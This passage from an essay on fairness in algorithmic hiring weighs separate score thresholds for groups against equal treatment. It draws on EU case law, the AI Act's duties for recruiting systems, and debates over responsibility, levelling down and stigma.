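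The Court has been more permissive about measures taken before hiring. In Badeck (2000), it allowed the German state of Hesse to reserve at least half of its training places for women in occupations where they were under-represented, partly because men could train elsewhere. Although EU law guarantees equal pay, the Court also allowed a Dutch ministry in Lommers (2002) to offer subsidised nursery places mainly to its female staff, provided that single fathers could get them on the same terms. Such help raises the value of a job to some people without changing anyone's wage, as in Penn and Patty's proposal to change the stakes.

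The EU's AI Act adds duties for hiring software but doesn't change these limits. It classifies systems for recruiting and evaluating applicants as high-risk, so their providers must examine training data for bias. Providers may exceptionally process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but this doesn't permit a separate hiring threshold for each ethnic group. The Act originally scheduled the duties for August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

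### Whose job it is to close the gap

Someone who thinks employers should apply one rule to everyone can agree that D's higher training costs are unjust but object to correcting the injustice in the hiring decision. The employer did not decide where to build colleges and usually doesn't know what training costs anyone. If it raises the bar for A, some members of A miss out on jobs they would otherwise have got, though they didn't decide where to build colleges either. A government that paid for better access to training could spread the cost over all taxpayers.

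The opposing view comes from work on substantive fairness by Ben Green and on algorithmic reparation by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang. They argue that a decision that reproduces an unjust social order is not fair just because its procedure or error rates are equal. Somerstep and colleagues present equality of responses as a formal version of their aim. However, Green's position does not depend on separate hiring bars for different groups, since he also recommends reforms that reduce how much people lose from an unfavourable decision.

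Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, make a similar case for decision rules that try to reduce existing disadvantage. They borrow Benjamin Eidelson's example of a bank that lends only to wealthy people because they are the most likely to repay. The bank's decisions may be very accurate, but people from poorer families never get the chance to build a business that would make them wealthier. In this way, a blind or accurate rule can preserve the inequality it measures.

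Employers' share of this responsibility depends on what causes the gap. In the two-score example, employers sustain the whole gap by refusing to hire D's high scorers, so equal treatment is enough to close it. In Hu and Chen's model, D's training costs are high because earlier generations did not get good jobs. Fabris and colleagues list several ways employers can contribute to such a history, including hiring through personal contacts, favouring prestigious universities, and using software that makes lower offers to people likely to accept them. But if D's training costs are high only because the nearest college is far away, an employer that rewards skill equally in both groups is not causing the gap in the same sense.

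An employer or vendor that can change a skills gap between groups may also have some responsibility for it. Coate and Loury argued that one firm among many has almost no influence on who trains. A vendor whose software screens applicants for 156 employers has much more. A company that accepts some responsibility could still choose to meet it by paying for training, which puts the burden on the company instead of on rejected applicants. But trained people may then work for a competitor, so each company has a reason to leave the expense to others. This favours a public programme or an industry-wide levy.

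### What a rejected applicant can claim

With hiring thresholds of 0.72 for group A and 0.50 for group D, an applicant who scores 0.6 is hired only if they belong to D. The two groups are equally skilled, yet the employer hires 75% of D's qualified applicants and 48% of A's. A rejected member of A can appeal to the old principle of justice that like cases deserve like treatment.

Schwöbel and Remmers draw on Reuben Binns to reply that deciding which cases are alike already requires a moral judgement. A score of 0.6 may represent a greater achievement for someone who found it harder to reach. This reply is good if a job is a reward for effort, but weaker if the purpose of hiring is to find people who can do the work, because how hard a skill was to acquire does not change how well someone uses it.

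Group membership is also a poor guide to who had the higher training cost. In the running example, if we pick one member of each group at random, the member of D has the lower training cost 40% of the time. In those cases, a lower bar for D would favour the person who could train more easily. Defenders of separate bars can reply that a test score is also a generalisation, since it indicates only how people with that score usually perform. But applicants can improve their scores by training, unlike their group membership, which training cannot change.

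Somerstep and colleagues argue that the same error can do more harm to a member of D, because members of an advantaged group may find it easier to get a wrong decision overturned. A rejected member of A with good contacts may also soon find another job. Error rates leave out this consideration in D's favour. But it again applies to only some members, and an employer could respond by making it easier for everyone to appeal or reapply.

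A further problem is that Somerstep and colleagues judge a rule by its steady state and don't consider the transition to it, which in hiring may take years. Applicants whom the employer rejects during the transition gain little from the next generation's equal odds, and members of D whom the old rule discouraged from training may now be too old to do so.

### Levelling down and stigma

Raising the bar for A from 0.5 to 0.72 while keeping D's at 0.5 closes the skill gap only by making A less skilled. Philosophers' levelling-down objection to such changes is that it is hard to see how a more equal situation is better if nobody in the worse-off group gains.

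Some egalitarians answer that the gap itself can be bad for D, because it affects how others regard the group or who gets into powerful positions. If jobs were scarce, a less skilled A would also leave more of them for D. These are reasons to care about the gap, but closing it by destroying skills harms A and anyone who depends on the work. A more defensible aim is to raise D's skills and measure progress by the remaining gap. An employer with that aim would lower D's bar from 0.72 to 0.50 if the law allowed it, but would not raise A's from 0.50 to 0.72.

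Opponents of separate bars also worry about stigma. With bars of 0.72 for A and 0.50 for D, 81% of the recruits from A are qualified but only 67% of those from D, even though the groups are equally skilled. Colleagues who noticed this might think less of everyone hired from D, including people who would have cleared the higher bar.

Equal treatment does not remove stigma, however. Under the common bar of 0.5, recruits from D are also less likely to be qualified than recruits from A, which gives colleagues a similar reason to doubt them. Separate weights or separate pay could remove that difference, though people may still resent visibly unequal treatment, as many Canadian apprentices did when women received larger grants. If a training grant makes the groups equally skilled and everyone then faces the same bar on an equally accurate test, recruits from both groups are equally likely to be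 qualified.
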